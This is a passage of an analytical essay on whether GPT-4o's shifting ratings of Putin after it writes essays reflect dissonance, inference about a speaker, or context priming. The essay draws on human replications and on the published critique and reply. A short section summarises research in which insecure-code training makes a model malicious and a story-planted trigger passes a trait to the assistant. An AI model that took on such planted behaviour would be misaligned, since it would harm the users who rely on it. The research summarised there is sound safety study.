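The comparison with people assumes that choice increases attitude change in humans. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and their collaborators tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 students in 19 countries. They based their study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only 30 participants and found an effect size of d = 2.40.

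Most of the students gave their opinions in a survey at least a week before the laboratory session. In the laboratory, the students learned that their university was considering a policy they were likely to oppose, nearly always a rise in tuition fees, and that a committee wanted arguments in favour. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told them to begin. In the high-choice group, the experimenter reminded them that taking part was voluntary, waited for them to agree, and gave them a form to sign. The students then had up to five minutes to write. A third group, also with high choice, suggested other topics for future committees to look into, so their writing didn't contradict their opinions.

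The table shows the averages after exclusions. Attitudes and felt freedom are on scales from 1 to 9, and feelings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Essay for the policy, high choice | Essay for the policy, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
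| Felt uncomfortable | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Writing in favour of the policy made students somewhat less hostile to it, but choice made no detectable difference. The d between the high-choice and low-choice groups was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Vaidis and colleagues had recruited far more students than they needed to detect a d of 0.2, and the result barely changed when they left out students who had not followed the essay instructions. An earlier review, which Lehr and colleagues cite as their benchmark for human effects, had reported a typical d of 0.81 for induced compliance.

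Pauer, Linne and Erb replied later in 2024 with *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*. As the title suggests, an obvious weakness of the method is that the choice is only an impression. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later commentary, describes the reply as a call for broader methods and historical perspectives, and uses evidence from military conscription and fraternity hazing. The replication team also published a follow-up, Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, on what to conclude from the result.

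The ratings of felt freedom partly support the objection. The low-choice group averaged 4.44, close to the middle of the scale, so many of those students did not feel compelled. But the high-choice group felt freer by about two points (d = 0.77), and if freedom drove attitude change, that difference should have had some effect. The objection would also count against many of the older experiments, which used a similar technique, and against the choice offered to GPT-4o. Lehr and colleagues cite the reply alongside those experiments to support the importance of choice, but the replication itself is not in their preprint's main reference list.

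If the replication is right, GPT-4o's shift without a choice, which Lehr and colleagues call atypical, is the more humanlike part of their result, because the students' attitudes also shifted without one. GPT-4o's ratings moved further when it had a choice, which Lehr and colleagues consider the most human part, but the largest study of people found no such difference.

A defender of dissonance could drop the emphasis on choice. Vaidis and colleagues point out that Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency, and that the attitude change they found after counter-attitudinal essays is compatible with it. But this defence would weaken Lehr and colleagues' argument. Context priming also predicts a shift without choice, and the choice effect was their reason for thinking that something other than priming was involved.

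GPT-4o might still have learned the choice effect from text. Psychologists have described it as an established finding for about sixty years, and the model's training data probably contained many such descriptions. In that case it would be reproducing what psychologists wrote about people, which may not match how people behave.

### Nobody measured discomfort

Festinger's theory requires discomfort, so Vaidis and colleagues asked students how uncomfortable and conflicted they had felt while writing. Students who argued for the policy reported more of both feelings than those who wrote the neutral essay, whether or not they had a choice.

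The evidence that discomfort caused the change is weak. Among students who argued for the policy with high choice, those who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted ended up less favourable to it. If people changed their views to relieve discomfort, one might expect the opposite. The students who changed most may have already relieved their discomfort, and Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test the role of feelings.

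There is no evidence either way for GPT-4o. Lehr and colleagues say that a language model cannot experience arousal or discomfort, and they measured no proxy for either. Asking the model how it felt would not help much, since it could describe unease simply because people in similar situations do. Researchers could instead look inside a model for a signal that rises after a counter-attitudinal essay and falls once the rating has changed. They would need access to the model's internal workings, and Lehr told Dolan that the mechanism is especially hard to study because OpenAI discloses so little about its models.

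Without such a measure, "dissonance" is only a label for a pattern in the ratings. Bem's theory predicts a similar pattern, so the ratings give no reason to prefer Festinger's explanation to Bem's.

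## The case for consistency with an inferred speaker

Someone who reads an essay praising Putin and then guesses how its writer would rate him will guess higher than they would have without the essay. They will probably guess higher still if they learn that the writer chose which side to argue. GPT-4o's ratings may be guesses of this kind, since the model generates the next reply of the speaker whose earlier replies, including the essay, are in its context window.

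Language models learn by predicting text, and people are fairly consistent in what they write. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style, and argues that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. For example, a model halfway through a newspaper column will predict the rest better if it has inferred the columnist's politics. In the Putin conversations, a model with this ability would use the 600 words of praise in the assistant's own reply to predict the assistant's ratings.

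The inferred-speaker explanation, like context priming, doesn't require GPT-4o to feel discomfort or have a drive to be consistent. But under this explanation, as under dissonance, the ratings depend on who wrote the essay and how free the writer was to refuse.

### Bem's outside observers

Daryl Bem applied a similar idea to people in 1967. His self-perception theory holds that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. When their internal cues are weak or ambiguous, he later wrote, they are "functionally in the same position as an outside observer" (quoted in Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, 2024).

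To support this, Bem described the dull-task experiment to people who had not taken part in it. They heard what one student had said about the tasks and how much the experimenter had paid him, then estimated how much he had really enjoyed them. Like the original students' ratings, their estimates were higher when the student was paid one dollar than when he was paid twenty. The observers couldn't feel the student's discomfort, so Bem argued that discomfort was not needed to explain the student's rating either. *Self perception theory*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Bem's suggestion that attitude ratings in dissonance experiments are judgments in which "the observer and the observed happen to be the same individual".

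Bem showed that outsiders can produce the pattern by inference, but the students may have produced it some other way. In a later experiment, reported in *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, observers watched participants do a dull task and then lie about it. The observers' estimates of the participants' enjoyment closely followed the participants' own ratings across the payment conditions. But they attributed the least enjoyment to the participants who had the most choice, contrary to every attribution theory of the time. These observers had seen the task for themselves, though, while someone judging the writer of an essay may have little to go on besides the essay.

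Lehr and colleagues mention Bem's theory, but they list "active self-perception" among the mental states that a language model cannot experience. The inference Bem described doesn't require experience. His observers made it about a stranger, and a model could in principle make it from the text.

### Readers judging essays about Castro

The closest human parallel to GPT-4o's ratings comes from Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*. They gave 51 students at Duke University an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba, presented as another student's answer in a politics exam. In some versions, the exam question printed above the essay specified whether the writer had to defend or criticise Castro's Cuba, and in others the writer could choose. The essays were deliberately mediocre, with familiar arguments and a few crossings-out.

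The readers then estimated how much the writer really agreed with ten statements about Castro and Cuba. Total scores could range from 10 (strongest opposition to Castro) to 70 (strongest support).

| | Writer could pick a side | Exam question set the side |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for Castro | 59.62 | 44.10 |
| Essay against Castro | 17.38 | 22.87 |
| Difference | 42.24 | 21.23 |

Readers drew stronger conclusions when the writer had a choice, as expected, but they also drew conclusions when the writer had no choice, which surprised Jones and Harris. The researchers wondered whether some students had missed the point about the exam question, so they ran a second experiment with opening speeches from a college debate, where everyone knows that speakers may defend views they do not hold. The tendency persisted, and psychologists now call it correspondence bias. Carleton College's teaching page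 *Possible Explanations* reports that researchers have replicated it with this method for more than 30 years.

GPT-4o's ratings show the same pattern as people's judgements of someone else's attitude. The difference between its average ratings after positive and negative essays was 2.32 standardised units in the Choice condition and 1.76 in the No-Choice condition. The comparison with people is an inference from two sets of averages, and neither experiment tested it. But it would explain GPT-4o's large shift without a choice, because people judging someone else's attitude normally show one too.

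Taking away the writer's choice halved the difference for the Castro readers but reduced it by only about a quarter for GPT-4o. This may be partly because GPT-4o had less choice to begin with. The exam question let the writer take either side without hinting at one, but the Choice prompt named the essay that the researchers needed.

The Castro result also weakens the argument that sensitivity to choice requires a self. The readers had nothing of their own at stake, but choice still affected their ratings because it gave them evidence about the writer. GPT-4o's choice effect could likewise show that the model represents a speaker and takes the speaker's circumstances into account. Lehr and colleagues' phrase "a point of cognitive reference" would cover that, but the claim that the model represents a speaker is much weaker than the claim that it has a drive towards consistency.

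### Surprising opinions carry more information

Jones and Harris predicted that choice would matter more when the opinion was unexpected. Few American students in the 1960s supported Castro, so a freely written defence of him should be revealing, while an attack would be unsurprising with or without a choice. In the exam experiment, choice moved readers' estimates by 15.5 points for essays in favour of Castro and 5.5 for essays against him. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant, with only 10 to 15 readers per group. Jones and Harris report support of varying strength for the prediction across their three experiments.

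The same prediction fits GPT-4o's ratings of Putin's impact on Russia, where praise was the less expected opinion and choice strengthened the effect of only the positive essays. Dissonance theory fits these ratings equally well, because an essay that is unexpected from this speaker also contradicts the speaker's existing attitude.

The two accounts differ when the essay agrees with the writer's existing view. Dissonance cannot explain why negative essays lowered the already unfavourable Russia rating, but inference about the speaker easily can. A speaker who gives mildly negative answers might be a mild critic or a harsh one, and a 600-word attack makes the harsh critic more likely.

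The ratings of Putin's economic effectiveness are harder to explain with the inferred-speaker reading. GPT-4o's control rating was favourable, so a negative essay should have been more informative about the speaker than a positive one. But in the No-Choice condition, a negative essay moved the rating by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.81 for a positive essay. The essays may have contained more about economic successes than failures, but nobody has checked.

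### What an ordered essay should reveal

An example with invented figures shows how strong the evidence from each kind of essay ought to be. Suppose there are 100 possible speakers, 50 who favour Putin and 50 who disapprove of him. The supporters would rate him 5 on the seven-point scale and the critics 3, so the best guess before seeing any essay is the average, 4.

If each speaker now chooses a side, and 40 of the supporters and 10 of the critics write a positive essay, then 40 of the 50 positive essays come from supporters. A reader of one of these essays should be 80% confident that its writer favours Putin, and the expected rating is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6.

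Next, order all of them to write a positive essay. Suppose that 48 supporters and 32 critics obey, and the rest refuse. Supporters wrote 48 of the 80 essays, so the confidence is 60% and the expected rating is 4.2. The general rule is:

odds after the essay = odds before × P(essay if the speaker favours Putin) / P(essay if the speaker disapproves)

The final fraction is 4 for the chosen essay (0.8 / 0.2) and 1.5 for the ordered one (0.96 / 0.64). If supporters and critics were equally likely to obey, the fraction for the ordered essay would be 1, and the essay would not be evidence of whether its writer was a supporter or a critic.

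Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, works out when an assigned essay carries no evidence about its writer's attitude. The person who assigned the side must have ignored that attitude, and the pressure to argue for it must work equally well on writers of every attitude. Readers often have some reason to doubt both conditions. An instructor might give students the side they prefer, and a reluctant writer might produce a weak essay.

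Jennings turns this into a model with attitudes on a line from −4 to 4. If a writer with attitude a must argue for position p under pressure of strength s, the expected position of the essay is:

a × (1 − s) + p × s

If the pressure is 0.5 and the requested essay is at +2, a critic at −2 will on average write something neutral, while a supporter at +2 will write what was asked. A reader who gets a strongly positive essay therefore has reason to suspect that the writer is a supporter. The model reproduces the pattern in the Castro averages when the pressure is set to zero for chosen essays and 0.6 for assigned ones. Jennings also collected estimates from 127 students and found a gap of 1.71 between writers assigned to opposite sides. The model gave the same gap, but only after a search for the pressure that fitted best. On this account, the readers reasoned sensibly from their assumptions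 about writers, even if those assumptions were wrong.

GPT-4o's ratings are harder to defend this way. In the invented example, the ordered essay moved the expected rating by 0.2 points and the chosen one by 0.6, a ratio of one third. GPT-4o's ratio was three quarters. To match it, the ordered essay would have to move the rating by 0.45 points, which happens only if about 18 of the 50 critics obey and 32 refuse. Allowing for the hint in the Choice prompt reduces the number of refusals needed. If 44 supporters and 22 critics would "choose" the positive essay, the ratio reaches three quarters when 29 critics obey and 21 refuse. But GPT-4o itself rarely refused on the ChatGPT website. So either the model overestimates how much an ordered essay reveals, as the Castro readers may have done, or something else produced much of the shift in the No-Choice condition.

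### Chat models as characters

The idea that a chat model speaks as a character is older than the Putin experiments. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing conversations with these models as role-play, so that researchers can talk about what the character believes or wants without claiming that the model itself has those beliefs or desires.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since published a fuller version. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that as a model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Further training then refines one of them, the Assistant, who answers the user. They say that the idea isn't original to them and that they are unsure how completely it explains AI assistants' behavior.

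*R²A* (2026) expresses the idea mathematically. It treats a model's output as an average over possible personas, weighted by how well each suits the task and the conversation so far. The example with 100 speakers used the same kind of average with two personas. This describes the model's behaviour and does not require the model to have separate parts for choosing a persona and acting it out.

The best evidence comes from training. A model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can also start to write about harming people. Marks and colleagues argue that the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character, because that is the sort of character who would write insecure code without being asked. The same training doesn't have this broad effect if the user's message explicitly asks for insecure code, because the Assistant is then just following instructions.

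The same reasoning applies to the ordered essay, and it predicts a larger discount than GPT-4o showed. But the comparison is loose, because training changes a model's parameters, while writing an essay about Putin only changes the text in its context window.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) has the same limitation. It trained models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could pass to the Assistant. In one case, friendly and helpful characters talked about crows in response to a trigger, and the Assistant picked up the habit. This supports the view that models represent the Assistant much as they represent other characters. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models that the same representations are often involved when a character's traits shift within a single conversation, which is closer to the evidence needed for this reading of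 the Putin result. None of this work tests political ratings after an essay.

### Reasons to doubt the reading

A model that followed the researchers' instruction to disregard the essay and answer from broad knowledge would not need clues about the speaker. But the same message asked for the model's "true perceptions", and it is reasonable to predict someone's sincere opinion from everything they have written.

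A bigger problem is that training has already taught the model a lot about the speaker. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post, summarises Anthropic's account as the claim that training teaches a model to treat one persona, the Assistant, as the source of all its text. The Assistant writes persuasive essays on either side for anyone who asks, so a defence of Putin should reveal very little about it. To answer this objection, the inferred-speaker explanation has to assume that training leaves the Assistant's opinion of Putin unsettled. GPT-4o's near-neutral leadership ratings and its variation between accounts are consistent with that assumption, and Bem's theory also applies best when a person's own view is unclear.

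Plain language models do not always reason like Bem's observers. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemma 2 to simulate participants in a version of the dull-task experiment. When the researchers gave the model no theory to follow, the average enjoyment rating was 0.40 in the control group, 1.15 for participants who agreed to praise the task for 5 dollars and 1.33 for those paid 200 dollars. The ratings rose with the praise, much as GPT-4o's did in the No-Choice condition. But a careful observer would give less weight to the praise from participants paid 200 dollars, and the ratings show no sign of that. Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, so GPT-4o might still have been capable of the inference.

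Matyas and colleagues also show that ratings alone cannot distinguish this reading from dissonance. They simulated one participant that looked for conflicts among its attitudes, beliefs and actions, then resolved them as Festinger described. Another, based on Bem, considered only what kind of person it was, what situation it was in, and what such a person would do there. Their ratings were almost the same, at 0.92 and 0.94 for the small payment and 0.09 and −0.02 for the large one. The researchers had adjusted the simulations by hand until they reproduced the classic results. In early versions, the participants kept finding ways to enjoy turning the pegs, such as treating it as meditation, so the researchers inserted a memory that it was tedious. The similar ratings show that both theories can produce the pattern, but not which one is right for people.

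Psychologists have tried to test the theories against each other in people by looking at arousal. In a 1974 experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper, participants took a placebo before writing an essay. As *Self perception theory* recounts, those who had a choice about writing it and expected the pill to make them tense did not change their attitudes, presumably because they blamed their discomfort on the pill. Self-perception theory does not obviously explain this result. The method can't be used on GPT-4o, which has no arousal to misattribute.

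### Results that would count against it

A better test would establish the speaker's opinion before the essay. Researchers could ask GPT-4o to rate Putin, leave that rating in the context window, have it write an essay for the other side, and then ask it to rate him again. If GPT-4o is inferring the speaker's opinion from the text, the essay should add little to what the first rating already shows, so the second rating should stay close to the first. Dissonance theory predicts a clear shift, at least when the prompt offers a choice, because the essay openly contradicts the first rating. A large shift would count against the inferred-speaker explanation.

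Researchers could also make the ordered essay uninformative about its writer's views. The No-Choice prompt did not explain why GPT-4o had to take a particular side. If the prompt said that a coin toss had decided the side and that every writer so far had complied, both of Jennings's conditions would roughly hold, and the rating shift should nearly disappear. If the shift persisted, the model might still be making the same mistake as the Castro readers, but the inferred-speaker interpretation would explain much less.

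The inferred-speaker account makes a more distinctive prediction about half-hearted essays. Jones and Harris found that when a writer under orders produced a balanced essay, readers concluded that the writer opposed the assigned side. Similarly, in Jennings's model, a writer who is under strong pressure to write at +2 but reaches only +1 is inferred to be at −0.72. So if GPT-4o is ordered to praise Putin and writes a lukewarm essay, its rating of him should fall. Context priming predicts a small rise, because the essay is still mildly positive.

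Bem's method could also test this explanation. Researchers could start a new conversation with GPT-4o, show it one of its essays and the request that prompted it, attribute the essay to an unnamed writer, and ask how that writer would rate Putin. If the explanation is right, the estimates should depend on whether the writer had a choice, as GPT-4o's own ratings did. An unfamiliar cover story would be best, in case the model recognises a famous experiment and repeats its textbook result. If choice changed the model's own ratings but not its estimates of the writer's, it would be hard to maintain that its ratings come from an inference about a speaker.

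The reading also depends on the model having written the essay, so the case for it would be weaker if an essay supplied by the user moved the ratings just as far. Researchers may be able to get more direct evidence from models whose internal workings they can inspect. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. If researchers found a pattern that tracked the speaker's opinion of Putin separately from the tone of the text, they could check whether it changed after the essay and whether suppressing it stopped the ratings from moving.

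## The case for context priming, and the authors' reply

On 27 August 2025, three months after the original article, PNAS published a letter by the psychologists Jamie Cummins, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey about the Putin experiments. They argue that GPT-4o's ratings involve neither cognition nor dissonance, and they report that the ratings also shifted in line with essays the user supplied. Lehr and his co-authors replied in the same journal.

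### How the tone of an essay could carry over

Context priming requires only ordinary text prediction. An article that has praised a politician for several paragraphs rarely goes on to condemn him, and most of the people it quotes will also approve of him. A model that predicts such articles well will give favourable words a higher probability after favourable ones, even if it doesn't track who is speaking.

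Some invented probabilities show how this could move a rating without involving an author, a choice or an opinion. Suppose that after an essay on the normal distribution, the model gives Putin's leadership a 3 with a probability of 30%, a 4 with 50% and a 5 with 20%. The average rating is 3.9. If 600 words of praise change the probabilities to 5%, 35% and 60%, the average rises to 4.55. GPT-4o's leadership ratings rose by about that much after positive essays.

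In their preprint, Lehr and colleagues call context priming a plausible interpretation of Study 1 "when taken in isolation". They also cite earlier research in which misinformation in one part of a conversation influenced a model's later answers. They favored dissonance as an explanation because the wording about choice affected the ratings in Study 2.

The disagreement is easier to see as two formulas. On a pure context-priming account, only the tone of the essay matters:

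average rating = f(tone)

Dissonance and inference about a speaker both allow for more:

average rating = f(tone, who wrote the essay, whether the writer had a choice)

Lehr and colleagues varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice about which essay to write, while Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay. A clear effect of either would show that the shorter formula is incomplete, but not what it is missing.

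### Is the context window a rival explanation?

Cummins and colleagues first object that Lehr and colleagues treat the "context window hypothesis" as a competitor to the idea that GPT-4o has something like a self. They call the context window "a fact, not a rival hypothesis". Everything a language model produces depends on the text in its context window, so in principle that text can explain any observed effect, including the choice effect. Talk of an analog of selfhood describes the same events at another level, which they call phenomenological. Such a description might be useful, but the effect is not evidence for it over other descriptions at that level.

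This is a fair criticism of the name "context window effect." The name is supposed to describe something that excludes a self, but if GPT-4o had a functional analog of a self, that analog would also have to operate through the text in the context window, because the model has nothing else to use in a conversation.

But Lehr and colleagues had attached a specific prediction to the label "context priming", that the effect should be the same whether or not GPT-4o was given a choice. This hypothesis could be wrong. Pointing out that the wording about choice was also in the context window doesn't defend it, because the hypothesis was about what in the context window matters.

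The letter's conclusion has the same problem. Cummins and colleagues attribute the results to the model's "sensitivity to general context". If this means only that the output depends on the input, it is true of every language model result and so doesn't explain these in particular. They may instead mean that the essay's tone carries over whoever wrote it, which is a real explanation but doesn't account for the choice effect.

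Few psychologists would be persuaded by a similar argument about people. Everything Festinger and Carlsmith's students said about the pegs depended on activity in their brains, but psychologists don't think this refutes dissonance theory. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object to this kind of reasoning in general. They call it "Justaism" when people dismiss language models as "just" something simple without specifying what the models lack.

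One objection is that a model is just a next-token predictor. Hussain and colleagues reply that a simple training objective need not produce a simple system. By the same logic, humans would be "just next-child producers", because evolution selected for reproduction. A model that learned to represent the goals of the people who wrote its training text might predict that text better. They add that the description is often inaccurate, because developers also train chat models in other ways after the prediction stage. Another objection is that a model is just a machine. They think this argument rules out machine cognition by definition, and they compare it with the old reluctance to credit animals with emotions or self-awareness.

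The letter's claim that GPT-4o's ratings are "not cognitive" because the context window explains them comes close to what Hussain and colleagues criticise. Cummins and colleagues don't define cognition or say what a model would have to do to show it. But they name one missing ability, distinguishing the model's own text from the user's, and they ran experiments to test it. Hussain and colleagues exempt this kind of empirical criticism. They also don't argue that language models have cognition, so their paper can't be used to show that GPT-4o experiences dissonance or has a self.

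Their main recommendation is to hold people and models to the same standards, which also creates a problem for Lehr and colleagues. To show that writing an essay changes people's attitudes through dissonance, psychologists would have to show that reading a similar essay changes them less. Otherwise ordinary persuasion would be enough to explain the change. Neither of the two main GPT-4o studies included a condition in which the model only read an essay.

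Hussain and colleagues also mention the objection that models merely reproduce patterns from their training. They say critics who raise it often give no evidence of how far the model relies on memory. The same complaint applies to the reasonable guess that GPT-4o learned the choice effect from decades of psychology papers.

### Small changes to a prompt can have large effects

Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that "nothing in the literature says this should be happening". Cummins and colleagues reply, in effect, that surprise is poor evidence of a self. Language models react to their prompts in many unintuitive ways, most of which have nothing to do with one. In their letter, they argue that Lehr and colleagues gave no reason to think the choice effect is different.

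One of the letter's examples is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which tested several models on the same tasks in formats that differed only in details such as capital letters, punctuation and spacing. For instance, the word "Passage" before a text might be in capitals, or a different separator might follow it. On one task, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 percentage points between its best and worst formats.

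That was the extreme case. For GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the median difference between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points across 53 tasks. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are weak evidence of how sensitive current ones are. But they show that a change nobody would think important can alter a model's answers considerably.

The comparison with the choice effect is imperfect. Sclar and colleagues kept the meaning of the prompt constant, while the sentence about choosing freely changes it. The formatting effects were also hard to predict, and a format that worked well for one model often didn't for another. By contrast, choice strengthened the effect of both positive and negative essays in Study 2.

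This is perhaps only weak evidence. If the Choice wording had an arbitrary influence on the ratings, equally likely to push them up or down after each type of essay, it would strengthen the effect of both types one time in four. A wording that simply made GPT-4o's answers follow the preceding text more closely would do so every time. Also, in the pilots, choice sometimes had an effect in only one direction, or none that the researchers could detect.

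Study 2's large sample doesn't settle the question either, because all 900 conversations used only one wording to offer a choice and one to give an order. More conversations with the same two prompts would give a more precise measure of the difference between them, but wouldn't show whether it comes from choice or from some other feature of the wording. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a model's performance across a range of plausible formats. For the Putin experiment, researchers could write 20 differently worded offers and 20 differently worded orders, then test whether the offers as a group produced larger rating shifts than the orders.

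Cummins and colleagues also cite research on changes to a prompt's meaning, which are closer to the change in Study 2. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made slight changes to wording that greatly changed what a question meant. Language models' answers then differed notably from people's, even when the model was CENTAUR, which had been further trained on data from psychological experiments. Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers should check models against human answers in every new use.

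Schröder and colleagues' examples partly support the letter. They suggest that a resemblance between GPT-4o and people under one wording could disappear under the next, and Lehr and colleagues compared GPT-4o with published results on people, not with people given the same prompts. But the examples show models and people differing, and Lehr and colleagues could answer that the choice effect is interesting because it resembles the human result. That answer would be more convincing if the large human replication had found a choice effect.

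A later example involves a resemblance that hardly anyone would attribute to a self. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, human participants, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 all judged a suspect's guilt from the same evidence in different orders. All three gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. By the rules of probability the order shouldn't matter, because the chance of two facts holding together is the same whichever one comes first:

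P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, but it did not disappear. So GPT-4o can show a humanlike irrationality in a task where it hasn't written anything, made a choice or taken a position it could defend. This doesn't establish what caused the Putin result, but it weakens any inference that a behavior involves a self because it is irrational and humanlike. It also suggests a test of context priming. If recent text has more influence than earlier text, putting several pages about something else between the essay and the ratings should reduce the shift.

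### Three experiments on who wrote the essay

In their letter, Cummins and colleagues reason that an essay can cause dissonance in GPT-4o only if the model distinguishes text it generated from text the user provided. To test whether it does, they repeated Study 1 three times, using Lehr and colleagues' prompts word for word. In each experiment, GPT-4o either wrote an essay or received one in the user's message, and the essay was either for or against Putin.

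They ran the first experiment through the chat interface, as Lehr and colleagues had done, and the second and third through the API. In the third, they put all the messages and the essay into one continuous block of text, which they labelled as written by either the model or the user. This version had no exchange of messages, so only the label distinguished the two authors.

In all three experiments, GPT-4o rated Putin more favourably after positive essays than after negative ones, whoever had provided the essay. The preprint of the letter describes this as "a general sensitivity to the content of prompts". The experiments had no control essay, so they measure the gap between ratings after positive and negative essays, but not how far each kind of essay shifted the ratings.

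The API experiments also show that the basic result does not depend on the ChatGPT website, which has hidden instructions and differs between accounts. Lehr and colleagues had given up on the API because of refusals, but Cummins and colleagues used it with the Study 1 prompts and still found an effect of the essay.

GPT-4o has only the text in its context window, including markers that label each turn as the user's or the assistant's. If a researcher uses the API to put an essay in the assistant's turn, the model calculates the same next-word probabilities as it would if it had generated the essay itself. Once the text is fixed, only the label can make a difference, regardless of who actually wrote the essay, so the cleanest test is to change the label and keep the text identical.

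Cummins and colleagues go further and say that the model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, because all text enters the context window and influences the output, whoever wrote it. But the markers that show who wrote each message enter the context window too. Developers train chat models on conversations in which one role asks and the other answers, and a model that ignored the markers would be a poor assistant. GPT-4o can evidently use the markers in general, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so when it rates Putin.

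### Was the effect the same for both authors?

Cummins and colleagues write that the ratings followed the essay "independent of its author". This could mean that an effect appeared with both authors, or that it was equally large with both. In the caption to their results, they report an effect of the essay in every condition of every experiment, which supports the first, weaker reading. They present the results as a bar chart with 95% confidence intervals. In the text of the letter, they give no sample sizes or averages, and no test of whether the effect differed between authors.

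The original authors' account predicts that GPT-4o's ratings of Putin will shift whether the user supplies the essay or GPT-4o writes it, but by different amounts. If priming produces the No-Choice shift and something like dissonance adds the rest, ratings after positive and negative essays from the user should differ by only 1.76 standardised units, the gap Study 2 found when GPT-4o had no choice. Essays that GPT-4o freely "chose" to write should produce the full gap of 2.32.

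Both gaps would be large and easy to detect, so a bar chart would show the positive bar far above the negative one for both authors, as the letter reports. The experiments would count against dissonance only if they showed that the gap for the user's essays was also close to 2.32.

We can estimate how many conversations that would take. If ratings vary as much as they did in the Choice condition of Study 2, with standard deviations of 0.397 after positive essays and 0.678 after negative ones, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is:

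√(2 × (0.397² + 0.678²) / n)

Here n is the number of conversations in each of the four combinations of essay and author. With 50 conversations in each, as in Study 1, the standard error is about 0.16 and the 95% confidence interval extends 0.31 on either side of the estimate. That would be enough to distinguish the predicted difference of 0.56 (2.32 − 1.76) from zero. With 15 in each, the interval extends 0.56 on either side, so even an estimate equal to the predicted difference would have an interval that reaches about zero. Cummins and colleagues have made their data and code public, so other researchers can compare the gaps directly.

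The experiments also leave out the condition that would be most informative about choice:

| | Choice wording | No-Choice wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the essay | Lehr and colleagues, Studies 1 and 2; Cummins and colleagues | Lehr and colleagues, Study 2 |
| User supplies the essay | Cummins and colleagues | Not in the original studies or the letter |

Cummins and colleagues showed that an essay can shift GPT-4o's ratings even when GPT-4o didn't write it. But Lehr and colleagues had based their case for a self on the larger shift that occurred when the prompt offered a choice. Cummins and colleagues could not test that effect because they repeated only Study 1, which always used the Choice wording.

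The missing condition would help distinguish the accounts because they predict different results. If choice matters because GPT-4o represents itself as the author, the wording should make no difference when the user supplies the essay. If the Choice wording simply makes the model more responsive to whatever text comes next, it should also strengthen the effect of an essay the user supplies.

### What a user's essay can reveal

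Even if the user's essays moved the ratings as far as GPT-4o's own, context priming would be only one possible explanation. GPT-4o might be agreeing with a user who seems to admire Putin, and nobody knows how well the instruction to disregard the essay prevents that. The essay's arguments might also persuade the model, for instance by reminding it of economic growth in the 2000s, whereas priming in the narrow sense is an effect of tone.

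Researchers could separate these possibilities with small changes to the user's message. The user could introduce the positive essay as propaganda they strongly disagree with. Context priming should still raise Putin's rating, because the praise is in the context window, whereas a tendency to agree with the user should lower it. Or the user could supply a glowing essay about a chef. If a favourable tone alone is enough, Putin's rating should rise a little. If the rating doesn't change, the effect depends on what the essay claims about Putin.

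The result is also a problem for the simple version of the idea that GPT-4o infers a speaker's opinions. An essay by the user is evidence of the user's opinions, not the assistant's. The idea could still accommodate a small effect from the user's essays, since an assistant may tend to agree with the people it talks to. But if the user's essays had as large an effect as the assistant's own, the inference would explain very little.

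The letter gives good reason to think that much of the original effect doesn't depend on authorship, but it doesn't show how much. Cummins and colleagues modestly conclude that the evidence doesn't favour any one psychological interpretation and could arise without an analog of a self, and their data and arguments support this. They also claim that the effects "were not due to any 'dissonance'", but supporting that claim would require evidence about the part of the effect that depends on choice.

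### The reply

The original authors, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, did not accept the criticism. The subtitle of their 2025 response, *Reply to Cummins et al*, describes GPT's dissonance as irrational and "alarmingly humanlike". In the opening summary, which Saichandran has posted on his website, they make two points.

In one of their replies, the authors say they never anthropomorphised the model. They write that they had clearly stated that GPT-4o mimics humanlike dissonance and that this does not indicate sentience. That is accurate, but Cummins and colleagues had not accused them of claiming sentience. The word "anthropomorphise" does not appear in Cummins and colleagues' letter, although they hint at something similar in their closing remark about the authors' "epistemic biases". They dispute the claim about an analog of selfhood, and denying sentience doesn't defend that claim.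 The denial also doesn't remove the original article's stronger claims about a drive and personhood.

More importantly, Lehr and colleagues say they "offer new data that invalidate CEH's evidentiary claim" (CEH is Cummins, Elson and Hussey). The summary doesn't describe the experiment, give any numbers, or specify which claim they mean, though the authorship experiments are the only new evidence in the letter.

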